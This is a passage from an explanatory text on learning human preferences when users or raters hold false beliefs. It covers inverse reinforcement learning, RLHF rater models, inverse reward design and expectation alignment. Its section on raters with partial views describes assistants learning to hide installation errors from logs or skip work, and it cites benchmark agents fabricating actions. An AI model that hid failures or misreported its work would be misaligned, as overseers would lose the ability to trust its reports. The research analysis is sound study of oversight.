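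The method assumes that she judges the robot against an ideal policy, which is the best one for her rewards in the world as she believes it to be. For each action the robot takes, this policy gives a probability that she would have chosen it. Her expected rating for the whole sequence is

highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n actions. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot takes three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 2.2. One action that makes no sense to her lowers the rating a lot, even if it was a good action in reality. The robot looks for the combination of rewards and beliefs that best explains all her ratings, taking into account how plausible each was to begin with.

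In one simulation, the user thought that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped, so she gave high ratings to actions that took the robot away from the places she wanted it to go. Two methods that assumed she understood the actions learned nearly the opposite of her preferences, with errors of 23.3 and 26.7. Gong and Zhang's method learned the right pattern, with an error of 12.2. Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to use ratings, had an error of 16.4.

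They also tested the method with people, who rated a robot that fetched coffee. When it rained, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but then it might spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a simpler mobile one. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the mobile robot). They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 compared with 2.83).

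The method recovered both differences from the ratings. When the researchers made it assume that participants understood the robots, it wrongly inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry. This is encouraging, but only 12 people per robot gave valid responses, and the researchers checked each result against a single question. Participants in this study were wrong about what the robot could do, and the next case examines this kind of error in more detail.

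The method also treats the robot's model as correct. If the ground were slippery and the robot didn't know, it would record the user's accurate belief as false and could send Elfie along the edge. An agent should be sure of its evidence before it overrules a user on safety.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

An agent that allows for false beliefs has more ways to explain the same behaviour. Elfie's user may think that the chance of slipping is one in three and that a fall loses her 100 points, or that the chance is one in thirty and a fall loses her 1,000. Either way, she expects to lose about 33 points on average, so she makes the same detours.

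On firm ground, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. But suppose Elfie later has to cross a place where the chance of slipping really is one in thirty. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the direct path is worth −4.5 and is slightly better than the detour at −5. If the penalty is 1,000, the direct path is worth −34.5 and the detour is much better. The agent needs to know which penalty is right, but it can't infer this from her earlier detours.

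The same confusion arises when a user seems too keen on an option. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, without a further constraint, a learner cannot tell a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about what an action will do.

Well-chosen questions can rule out some explanations. The agent could show the user a long path and a short one that both stay far from the holes. Her belief about the edges would not affect this choice, so if she picks the short path, she probably doesn't like walking for its own sake. She might still dislike being near an edge even when it is safe. To find out, the agent could tell her that the ground is firm and see whether she changes her mind, much as the researchers did in the trial.

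But no amount of observed behaviour can rule out every wrong explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Even an agent that knew what she would do in every possible situation could explain her behaviour in several ways:

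- She wants the cookie and plans sensibly, given what she believes.
- She wants the exact opposite, and always chooses the worst plan for getting it.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever her rewards were.
- Her only wish at each moment is to do the thing she then does.

All four fit her behaviour perfectly. Any reward function fits if the agent is free to choose the planner. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the agent follows could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

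Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argued that preferring simplicity does not help here. The last two explanations are among the simplest, because they contain little more than a description of what she does. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the rewards and the planner.

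The agent therefore needs an assumption about people that it cannot get from their behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They suggest that people already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies when the planner is unknown. They assume that the user chooses well given what she believes about the world, which rules out a user who always picks the worst plan and one who acts the same way whatever she wants. They accept that several combinations of rewards and beliefs may still fit, as with the two chances of slipping, and their method uses its starting assumptions to choose between them. The approach is reasonable when people have thought about their choices, but it could wrongly attribute a careless choice to a false belief.

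### When the user states the false belief

Sometimes the user states a false belief or builds it into her request, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. An agent based on a language model may then plan as if the belief were true.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this at single decision points in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on web, office and programming tasks, saved the situation just before a likely mistake, and had different language models choose the next action. Sometimes the user's goal was impossible, such as filling in a field that the page did not have. In these cases, 41% to 65% of responses from the models with complete results were clear fabrications, such as clicking a button that did not exist. When the instructions were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, the range was 20% to 49%.

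These figures show that the problem exists, but not how common it is now. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the second group of cases mixes false information with information that was only vague. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judges on about 76% of a sample.

An agent can guard against a user's mistakes by treating what the user says as a claim that may need checking. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, developed a rule for this and tested it in a simulated household described in text. When a user says where an object is, the agent can accept the claim, reject it, look for itself or ask the user about it. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

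In one task, the user says that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent thinks this is equally likely to be true or false. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1, so accepting or rejecting the claim straight away has an expected penalty of 0.5. Asking the user has a penalty of 0.25, and looking in the cabinet has a penalty of 0.10. The agent opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

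Checking everything would waste time, so a second version of the rule also uses experience of where objects tend to be. Suppose a saltshaker was in the claimed place 30 times in earlier games and never in the alternative. The agent then gives the claim a probability of (30 + 1) ÷ (30 + 0 + 2), or 97%. The expected penalty for accepting the claim is 0.03, which is less than the penalty for looking, so the agent accepts it without checking. In two tests, with 340 and 308 scenarios, this version needed fewer actions and questions than the first but made four errors in each.

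The simulated users made their claims in a standard form, and the agent could always see everything in an open cabinet. The tests show that the rule works under those conditions, but not how easily a false claim would mislead a language model or how well the model would follow the rule in a real conversation.

Some claims also take more work to check. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot is told to find an object that is not where the user thinks it is, and it has to explore the area before it can report the object missing.

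The cliffs are an even harder case. Looking in a cabinet is safe and takes little effort, but the agent could fall if it walked along an edge to check whether it is slippery. Asking the user again would not help, because she sincerely believes the edge is slippery. The agent would need safer evidence, such as testing its grip on the same kind of tile well away from the edge.

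## Raters who misjudge the agent or see only part of what it did

A driverless car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater, someone who judges an agent's behaviour in order to train it, watches the car take each road and says which she prefers. She may be the user or stand in for many users. She will prefer the short road if she thinks the car drives perfectly and the long one if she thinks it drives badly.

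Elfie's user was wrong about the ground. This rater knows the roads well, but her feedback is still skewed if she misjudges the car. She may also see only part of what it did. Both problems affect language models, since developers often train them on people's comparisons.

### How comparisons train an agent

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

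1. Raters compare pairs of segments and choose one from each pair. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, such as a minute of driving.
2. A program fits a reward model to their choices. This is a reward function learned from data.
3. The agent practises and adjusts its policy to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

To fit the reward model, the program checks how well a candidate reward function predicts the raters' choices. With noisy rationality and two options, the prediction is

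P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the candidate gave to the rater's choice. If a candidate values the short road at 3 and the long one at 1, with β = 1, it gives the short road a probability of 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the rater chooses the short road and 2.13 if she chooses the long one. The program adjusts the reward function to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

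*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons determine the value of every segment, up to a constant added to all of them that does not affect which policy is best. The proof assumes that the rater sees everything and chooses as the formula predicts.

The formula also does not define "value". The most common definition is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. This sum ignores everything that happens afterwards, so a segment that ends with the car skidding towards the cliff gets no penalty for the fall. An alternative is regret, which measures how much worse each action was than the best one available, assuming that the agent acts perfectly from then on.

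### What the rater thinks the agent can do

Real agents are seldom perfect, and raters may not expect them to be. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a preference model in which the rater imagines how this particular agent will behave. Leaving out the discount on later steps, it is

P(segment) ∝ exp(α × sum of the advantages of its actions).

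An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the imagined agent would do on average in the same state. The coefficient α plays the same role as β. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, the formula becomes the regret model.

In the paper's smallest example, an agent chooses between a safe step, which leads to an outcome worth 0, and a risky step. After the risky step, it must choose again. One action wins 10 points and the other loses 10. The rater compares only the opening steps, so she has to guess what the agent would do next. If she thinks it would choose the winning action with probability p, the risky step is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) to her. With α = 0.25, the models make these predictions:

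| Preference model | Risky step minus safe step | Chance she prefers the risky step |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 10 | 92% |
| Belief that the agent wins 90% of the time | 8 | 88% |
| Belief that the agent wins 30% of the time | −4 | 27% |

A rater who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time, when it would win only 30%, will usually teach it to take a risk that loses 4 points on average. If a rater underrates a skilled agent, the agent learns to accept 0 points when it could have averaged 8.

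Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by its results. It is the one whose comparisons lead to the best policy that training could produce from the given pairs of segments. Let δ be the difference between the value the rater puts on one action in one state and its value under the ideal belief. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

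A mistake of size δ can change which action the rater prefers only if the two actions differ in value by at most δ, so the agent loses at most δ each time it takes the wrong one. The bound divides δ by 1 − γ to allow for an agent that keeps returning to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the total loss could be ten times δ. In the small example, the agent faces the choice only once. Ignoring discounting, the rater who believes 90% when the right figure is 30% is off by 12 points, and the agent loses 4 because of her mistake.

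The proof requires single-step segments, raters who make no random errors, and an agent that obeys every preference and can learn a separate action for each state. The bound therefore explains how a mistaken belief does harm, but it does not predict how much harm it would do with a large language model.

In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues varied how far the rater's beliefs about the agent were from the ideal. The beliefs closest to the ideal usually led to the best policy, and assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake. This agrees with the theory. Assuming a perfect agent is right if raters give unlimited, noiseless comparisons and the agent can carry out any policy, but it may be wrong if comparisons are few or noisy, or if the agent is too limited to learn the best policy.

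Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. They used priming to change how capable participants thought the agent was, and this changed the participants' preferences by a statistically significant amount.

The regret model does not predict this, because it assumes that every rater imagines perfect behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people may instead judge an agent by what it seems able to do now, by their experience of similar agents, or by a guess at the best that such agents could do. A rater whose beliefs come from older, less capable cars would underrate a new one.

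One remedy is to tell raters how capable the agent is, but ideally they would know how capable it will be after training, and nobody knows that when they start work. Their comparisons can also go out of date. If raters reject cliff roads because they correctly judge that this year's car drives badly, the reward model may learn that cliff roads are bad in themselves, and next year's better car would still avoid them.

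### What the rater cannot see

A rater who judges the agent's abilities correctly can still rate it wrongly if she doesn't see everything it does. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software on a user's computer while the rater reads only a log of messages. The assistant can try the installation normally, try it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log, or skip it.

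Suppose the installation works half the time, and a working program is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worse, at −5, because the user can't fix a problem she doesn't know about. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

If the log contains no message, the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid a failure, she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The table compares the true average value of each policy with its average value to the rater.

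| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on the rater's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, she would have to believe that more than 80% of empty logs result from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and their simulated assistants changed behaviour at exactly the threshold they predicted.

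This is called deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates its value by more on average. Here her average overestimate is 2 for the learned policy and 0 for the best one. Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intent on the assistant's part, only a training process that rewards whatever looks good in the log.

The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up value to make good work visible. Suppose a successful installation normally prints nothing. The assistant can print a long, detailed log to prove it did the work, but the rater dislikes reading it. If she suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to print the detailed one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work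 and leaves no time to plan the next step.

A rater who trusts the assistant can also teach it the wrong behavior. If she assumes that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation, because skipping always leaves the log empty, whereas a real attempt sometimes produces an error. In the simulations, the standard method learned to skip the work when the rater was trusting and to print the long log when she was suspicious. It didn't learn the best policy in either case, which was to install the software quietly.

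Lang and colleagues prove that these two problems cover every case of a certain kind. Suppose each state always produces the same observation. If the learned policy is worse than the best policy but looks better to the rater, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity:

value to the rater = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

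The left side is higher and the true value is lower for the learned policy than for the best one, so the learned policy must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

If the learning program had an accurate model of what the rater saw and what she would conclude from it, it could allow for her limited view by treating her choices as evidence about the values she expected. But some ambiguity can remain, because a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 6. Values of 16 with hidden errors and −4 with visible ones have the same average, so they predict the same choices. No number of comparisons can rule them out, and a program that learned them would teach the assistant to hide errors again.

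In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a program given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the test where the program failed and in one where it succeeded, a success Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

The larger difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Beliefs vary between people, and nobody imagines every possible state of a computer when reading a log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory of such belief models for tasks too complex for people to evaluate reliably.

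Another approach, presented in *RLHS* (2026), is to show raters plausible simulated outcomes before asking for feedback. For example, a rater might see how a recommended restaurant turned out in the simulation before she scores the recommendation. The paper tested the method on restaurant recommendations and advice on marketplaces and online courses, and reports substantially better alignment than standard RLHF, including in evaluations by people. However, if the simulated outcomes come from the agent's own model of the world and that model is wrong, the rater will judge the advice by an outcome that would not have happened.

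Lang and colleagues mention that developers could also pay for a full inspection of some cases and use the log alone for the rest. In the installation example, an inspector who checked the computer would find the hidden failures.

### Changing how people compare

These remedies fit the learning program to the rater or give her better information. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to make raters choose as the program already assumes they do.

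Participants compared routes for a delivery van on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Besides models based on partial return and regret, the study used one based on the change in expected return. This change is the sum of the rewards in a segment plus the best return available from its last state, minus the best return available from its first state.

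The models can disagree about simple choices. Suppose the goal is five moves away, and the only coin is two moves away in the opposite direction. One segment shows two moves towards the goal, and the other shows two moves to the coin.

| Measure | Towards the goal | To the coin | Preferred segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 | To the coin |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | Towards the goal |
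| Change in expected return | −2 + 47 − 45 = 0 | −1 + 43 − 45 = −3 | Towards the goal |

If a rater judges by regret but the program assumes she judges by partial return, it will infer from her choice that she dislikes coins or enjoys driving. Regret and change in expected return always agree when actions have certain effects. When chance affects the outcome, the two may differ, because a good decision can still turn out badly.

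Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three kinds of intervention. They showed participants the partial return or regret of each segment, trained them to calculate it, or reworded the question. In the reworded version, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. They randomly assigned people to an intervention or a control group. The last column of the table shows whether a reward function learned from the intervention group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than one learned from the control group's.

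| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Did choices fit the model better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figures | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Show the figures | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
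| Train, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Better |
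| Reword the question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing the figures had a clear effect but is impractical, because computing them requires the reward function that the program is meant to learn. Training participants is more realistic. For regret, it worked in the same game but did not carry over to a new one, perhaps because the calculations tired people out. Participants also tended to follow regret without any training, which left less room for improvement.

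Rewording the question takes the least effort and had the smallest effects, some of them unintended. In the game with chance, the researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to think about the change in expected return, but this significantly shifted their choices towards regret.

People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward function learned from their choices did worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return itself, because comparisons based on it may not contain enough information to identify the reward. The result is an exception to the paper's conclusion that every kind of training improved the learned reward.

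The significance levels also look stronger than the evidence warrants. The tests compared individual choices, with about 50 from each person in the training experiments. Choices by the same person are not independent, so ten people who each make 50 comparisons provide less evidence than 500 people who each make one.

Training raters to use regret is also risky. Regret assumes perfect behaviour after every action, so raters learn to assume a perfect agent, which was often the wrong belief in Dandekar and colleagues' simulations. A rater trained this way would choose the cliff road even for a car that drives badly.

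### Does training change what people want?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their training leaves a person's underlying reward function alone and changes only how she turns it into a choice between two segments. The rater with the van values coins and fuel exactly as before, but she now chooses between segments in the way the learning program assumes. This is their reply to the concern that it seems circular to train people to give answers that suit the program when the agent is supposed to learn what they want.

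That reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers taught everyone the same reward function before the comparisons began. They also checked whether the interventions had merely taught people more about the points, and concluded they had not. But because the researchers supplied the rewards, the experiments could not show whether training changes preferences people already have.

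Outside the game, people may have no fixed reward function to protect, because they often construct their preferences as they answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. They add that annotators may have no genuine opinion, or may interpret identical questions differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly agree, writing that raters' judgements are better understood as survey answers than as observations of stable preferences. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the training leaves an underlying reward unchanged.

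Suppose a developer trains a rater to add up rewards and then asks her to compare two replies to a grieving customer. Nobody has told her how many points tact is worth, so she would have to make up a number, and the training might affect which number she chose. She might also leave out an objection she could not express in points. Researchers could test for these effects by training people in different preference models, letting them use the resulting agents for a while, and asking them in ordinary words whether the agents did what they wanted.

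Rewording the question carries less risk, as long as the developer records which question each rater answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of comparisons for different models and learning from all of them. A rater may think that winning a lottery is better than losing it but that buying a ticket is a bad decision. She can say both if the developer asks about outcomes and decisions separately.

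## Two confused switches: correcting a reward function written under false beliefs

An agent can press one of two switches and then cannot act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state and mistakenly believes that the left switch leads there, so she gives the agent 1 point for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. The agent knows where each switch leads, but it presses left because that earns more points, and it ends up in the unsafe state.

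Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use two switches like these in *Expectation Alignment* to examine what makes a reward function wrong. The user's reward function is unambiguous, and the agent maximises it perfectly. The feedback is skewed because she chose the reward values based on false beliefs about the world.

### The expectations behind a reward function

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user starts with expectations about which states the agent will visit, then looks for a reward function that will produce that behaviour. They write each expectation as a set of states, a relation such as = or >, and a number between 0 and 1. The expectation constrains the set's occupancy frequency, which measures how often the agent is in those states, with later visits counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent passes through once, after three steps, has a frequency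 of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state it never visits has a frequency of 0.

All the user's expectations together form her expectation set. For the switches, it has two members:

- The frequency of the safe state is greater than 0.
- The frequency of the unsafe state equals 0.

The notation only has to express where a user wants the agent to go. People do not think about switches in these terms, and Mechergui and Sreedharan do not claim that they do.

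A reward function is human-sufficient if, in the user's model, every policy she thinks the agent might choose meets all her expectations. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one of the best policies in the agent's model breaks one of those expectations. Giving 1 point for left and 0 for right is both human-sufficient and misspecified, so the user would find nothing wrong with it however carefully she checked.

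### Why no reward for pressing a switch suits both models

The paper's main theorem is that, for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The two-switch example proves this. The agent acts only once, so a reward function for its actions consists of two numbers, one for each switch, and only three cases are possible.

| Points for left and right | Best action | Where the user thinks it leads | Where it really leads |
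|---|---|---|---|
| Left is higher, such as 1 and 0 | Left | Safe | Unsafe |
| Right is higher, such as 0 and 1 | Right | Unsafe | Safe |
| Equal, such as 0 and 0 | Either | Either | Either |

No reward function passes both tests. If left is higher, the user approves and the agent goes to the unsafe state. If right is higher, the agent goes to the safe state, but the user would reject the reward function because she expects right to lead to the unsafe state. If the two are equal, the user might still approve if she assumes the agent will break the tie by pressing left. But left is then also one of the best actions in the agent's model, where it leads to the unsafe state, so the reward function is misspecified.

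The agent can still be controlled, since giving 0 points for left and 1 for right works in the agent's model. But the user would not write that reward function, or accept it if the agent proposed it, until someone corrected her belief about the switches.

The proof also depends on giving points for actions. Suppose she instead gives 1 point for being in the safe state and 0 for being in the unsafe one. This reward function works in both models, because it makes left the best action in her model and right the best action in the agent's, and each action leads to the safe state in that model. The proof excludes it because the paper's notation attaches rewards to actions, and the agent has no actions left once it reaches an end state.

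Rewards on states would solve many larger problems too. If the user wants the agent to reach one goal and never enter certain places, she can reward the goal and set a large enough penalty for each forbidden place. This reward function works in both models as long as her expectations can be met in each. The theorem still holds, because it is only about whether bad cases exist, but such cases are rarer than the switches example makes them seem. The paper's tests attach rewards to states.

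### Treating the written reward as evidence

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for one "true" reward function that holds in both models, and that this rules out inverse reward design. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, given the environment she had in mind while writing it.

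In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she hadn't considered, and drives through it because the reward function doesn't penalise lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

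P(written reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

With no lava in training, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would both be satisfied with the same written reward. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about whether the designer minds lava as it was before seeing the reward.

The robot then has to act on those doubts. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A route through lava takes 4 steps and a route around it takes 7. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that lava is harmless and a 20% chance that it subtracts 10 points.

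| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 6 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Around it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward instead, so it goes around. The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even if it is valuable, like the giant pot of gold in their example.

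Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when no sensor reading meant "lava". Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. For inverse reward design, the sorting made it harder to find reward functions that matched the behaviour in training and to tell how uncertain they were. The designers were simulated, and the researchers left systematic human errors to later work.

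The switches do not refute this method, because it assigns rewards to states. Suppose the agent interprets the user's feedback using her mistaken model of the environment, and starts out thinking she is equally likely to want the safe state or the unsafe one. The state she wants is worth 1 point to her. With β = 2, she would reward the left switch with a probability of 88% if she wanted the safe state and 12% if she wanted the unsafe one. When she rewards the left switch, the agent becomes 88% sure that she wants the safe state, so it presses the right switch, which actually leads there.

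This works only if the agent knows that she has confused the switches. An agent that assumes she designed the reward for the real switches will conclude that she wants the unsafe state. Both methods infer the outcomes the user had in mind from the reward values she wrote, so both require knowledge of the world she was imagining. They differ mainly in that inverse reward design produces probabilities over reward functions, while expectation alignment produces lists of states that the agent can ask about.

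Later work also gave inverse reward design more evidence about the intended reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the agent combines them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the agent then queries the user about the states it is most uncertain about.

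### How experts write reward functions

People also write bad reward functions when they understand the task and the agent's actions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

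A reward function that gave 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each final reward function. 83% of the reward functions led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

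One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Drinking earns 0.3 points a step. Eating earns 0.7 more per step, but only for about ten steps before the agent gets thirsty, so a meal gains about 7 points over drinking. The agent then has to walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 a step, which is 1.3 worse than drinking, so it loses 11.7 points over the nine steps.

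This participant judged how good each state was and overlooked how the points would add up. Most participants (83%) described their choices similarly, and only 30% mentioned accumulated rewards. Booth and colleagues consider this approach the main cause of the faulty reward functions.

They also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward functions, meaning they abandoned an earlier version that worked better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less convincing because a difference of 20,000 points, or 2% of the highest possible score, was enough to count, and chance differences between training runs could be that large.

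The study covers one small task, and seven of the "experts" were undergraduates. But most real tasks are more complex, so the failure rate is hard to dismiss. The gap between 83% and 47% fits the idea behind inverse reward design, because many reward functions worked in some layouts and failed in others. The endless drinking fits less well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the written reward should encourage approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment, but the reward that led to the drinking does not do so when the food is far away.

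A designer could catch such errors by comparing whole runs. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani et al., 2024) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of the agent's behaviour matches a person's. A designer who saw a long run of drinking ranked above a run with regular meals would notice the problem at once.

### From the reward function to a list of questions

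Mechergui and Sreedharan designed their algorithm for users who want the agent to visit certain states and avoid others. It takes as input the agent's model, the user's model and her reward function. It assumes she expects the agent to follow a policy that is optimal for that reward function in her model.

To infer her wishes, the agent works out what her reward function would lead to in her model. Reading them straight from the numbers would be unreliable, because people give points for intermediate steps they don't care about in themselves and leave out states they think the agent will always or never reach.

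1. For each state, it checks whether any optimal policy in her model visits it. If none does, the state goes on the "avoid" list.
2. It also checks whether any optimal policy in her model skips the state. If none does, the state goes on the "visit" list.
3. In its own model, it looks for a policy that visits everything on one list and avoids everything on the other. If it finds one, it goes ahead without asking.
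4. Otherwise, it finds the policy with the smallest total conflict and asks about the states involved, for example "Do I need to avoid this place?"
5. If she says yes, that state becomes a hard condition. If she says no, the agent drops it from the list. It then searches again, and reports that there is no solution if the hard conditions cannot all hold.

The first two steps rely on the definition of human-sufficient. If every optimal policy in her model meets her expectations, then a state that at least one of them visits cannot be forbidden, and a state that at least one of them skips cannot be required. The lists therefore include every state she cares about, along with many that she doesn't. The tea-making robot found an upper limit on its user's goal in the same way, but it started from a plan.

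In the two-switch example, the only optimal policy in the user's model is to press left, which leads to the safe state. So the safe state goes on the visit list and the unsafe state goes on the avoid list. In the agent's model, pressing right satisfies both lists, so the agent presses right without asking the user anything.

Now suppose the right switch really leads to the safe state through a service corridor, which the user thinks the agent can never enter. No policy in her model enters the corridor, so it is on the avoid list, and the agent asks her whether it must be avoided. If she doesn't mind, the agent presses the right switch. If the corridor is full of people, she can say so, and the agent reports that it has no acceptable policy.

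The agent does all this with linear programs, which here find the best occupancy frequencies under linear constraints. To check whether an optimal policy can visit a state, for example, the agent fixes the total reward at its maximum and maximizes that state's frequency. Good methods exist for solving such programs, but the agent must solve two for every state before it can plan.

The search for the smallest conflict adds up discounted occupancy frequencies, which give less weight to places the agent enters later, so it does not minimise the number of questions. With a discount factor of 0.9, one unwanted place entered after the first step counts for 0.9, while two entered after 20 and 21 steps count for about 0.23 together. The agent would choose the policy with the two late conflicts and ask two questions instead of one.

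The search also ignores the points in the reward function. If the user subtracted a point for each step because she was in a hurry, the penalty affects the lists but not the final choice, so the agent could pick a slow policy that satisfies both lists.

### Tests in five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding randomly chosen places. The user's model differed slightly from the agent's in each kind. She did not know about a movable walkway, or was wrong about obstacles, usable doors, types of ground or open paths. A program answered the questions correctly.

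The baseline, which Mechergui and Sreedharan describe as a modified form of inverse reward design, involved no questions. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest grid of each kind.

| Domain | Grid sizes | Questions asked | Expectations the baseline broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4×4 and 11×11 | 2.2 and 14.25 | 1.6 and 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4×4 and 11×11 | 2.4 and 11.75 | 1.4 and 6.0 |
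| Four Rooms | 5×5 and 12×12 | 1.4 and 4.44 | 1.42 and 1.0 |
| Puddle | 5×5 and 11×11 | 3.0 and 2.44 | 1.13 and 1.3 |
| Maze | 3×3 and 9×9 | 1.66 and 7.5 | 1.0 and 1.42 |

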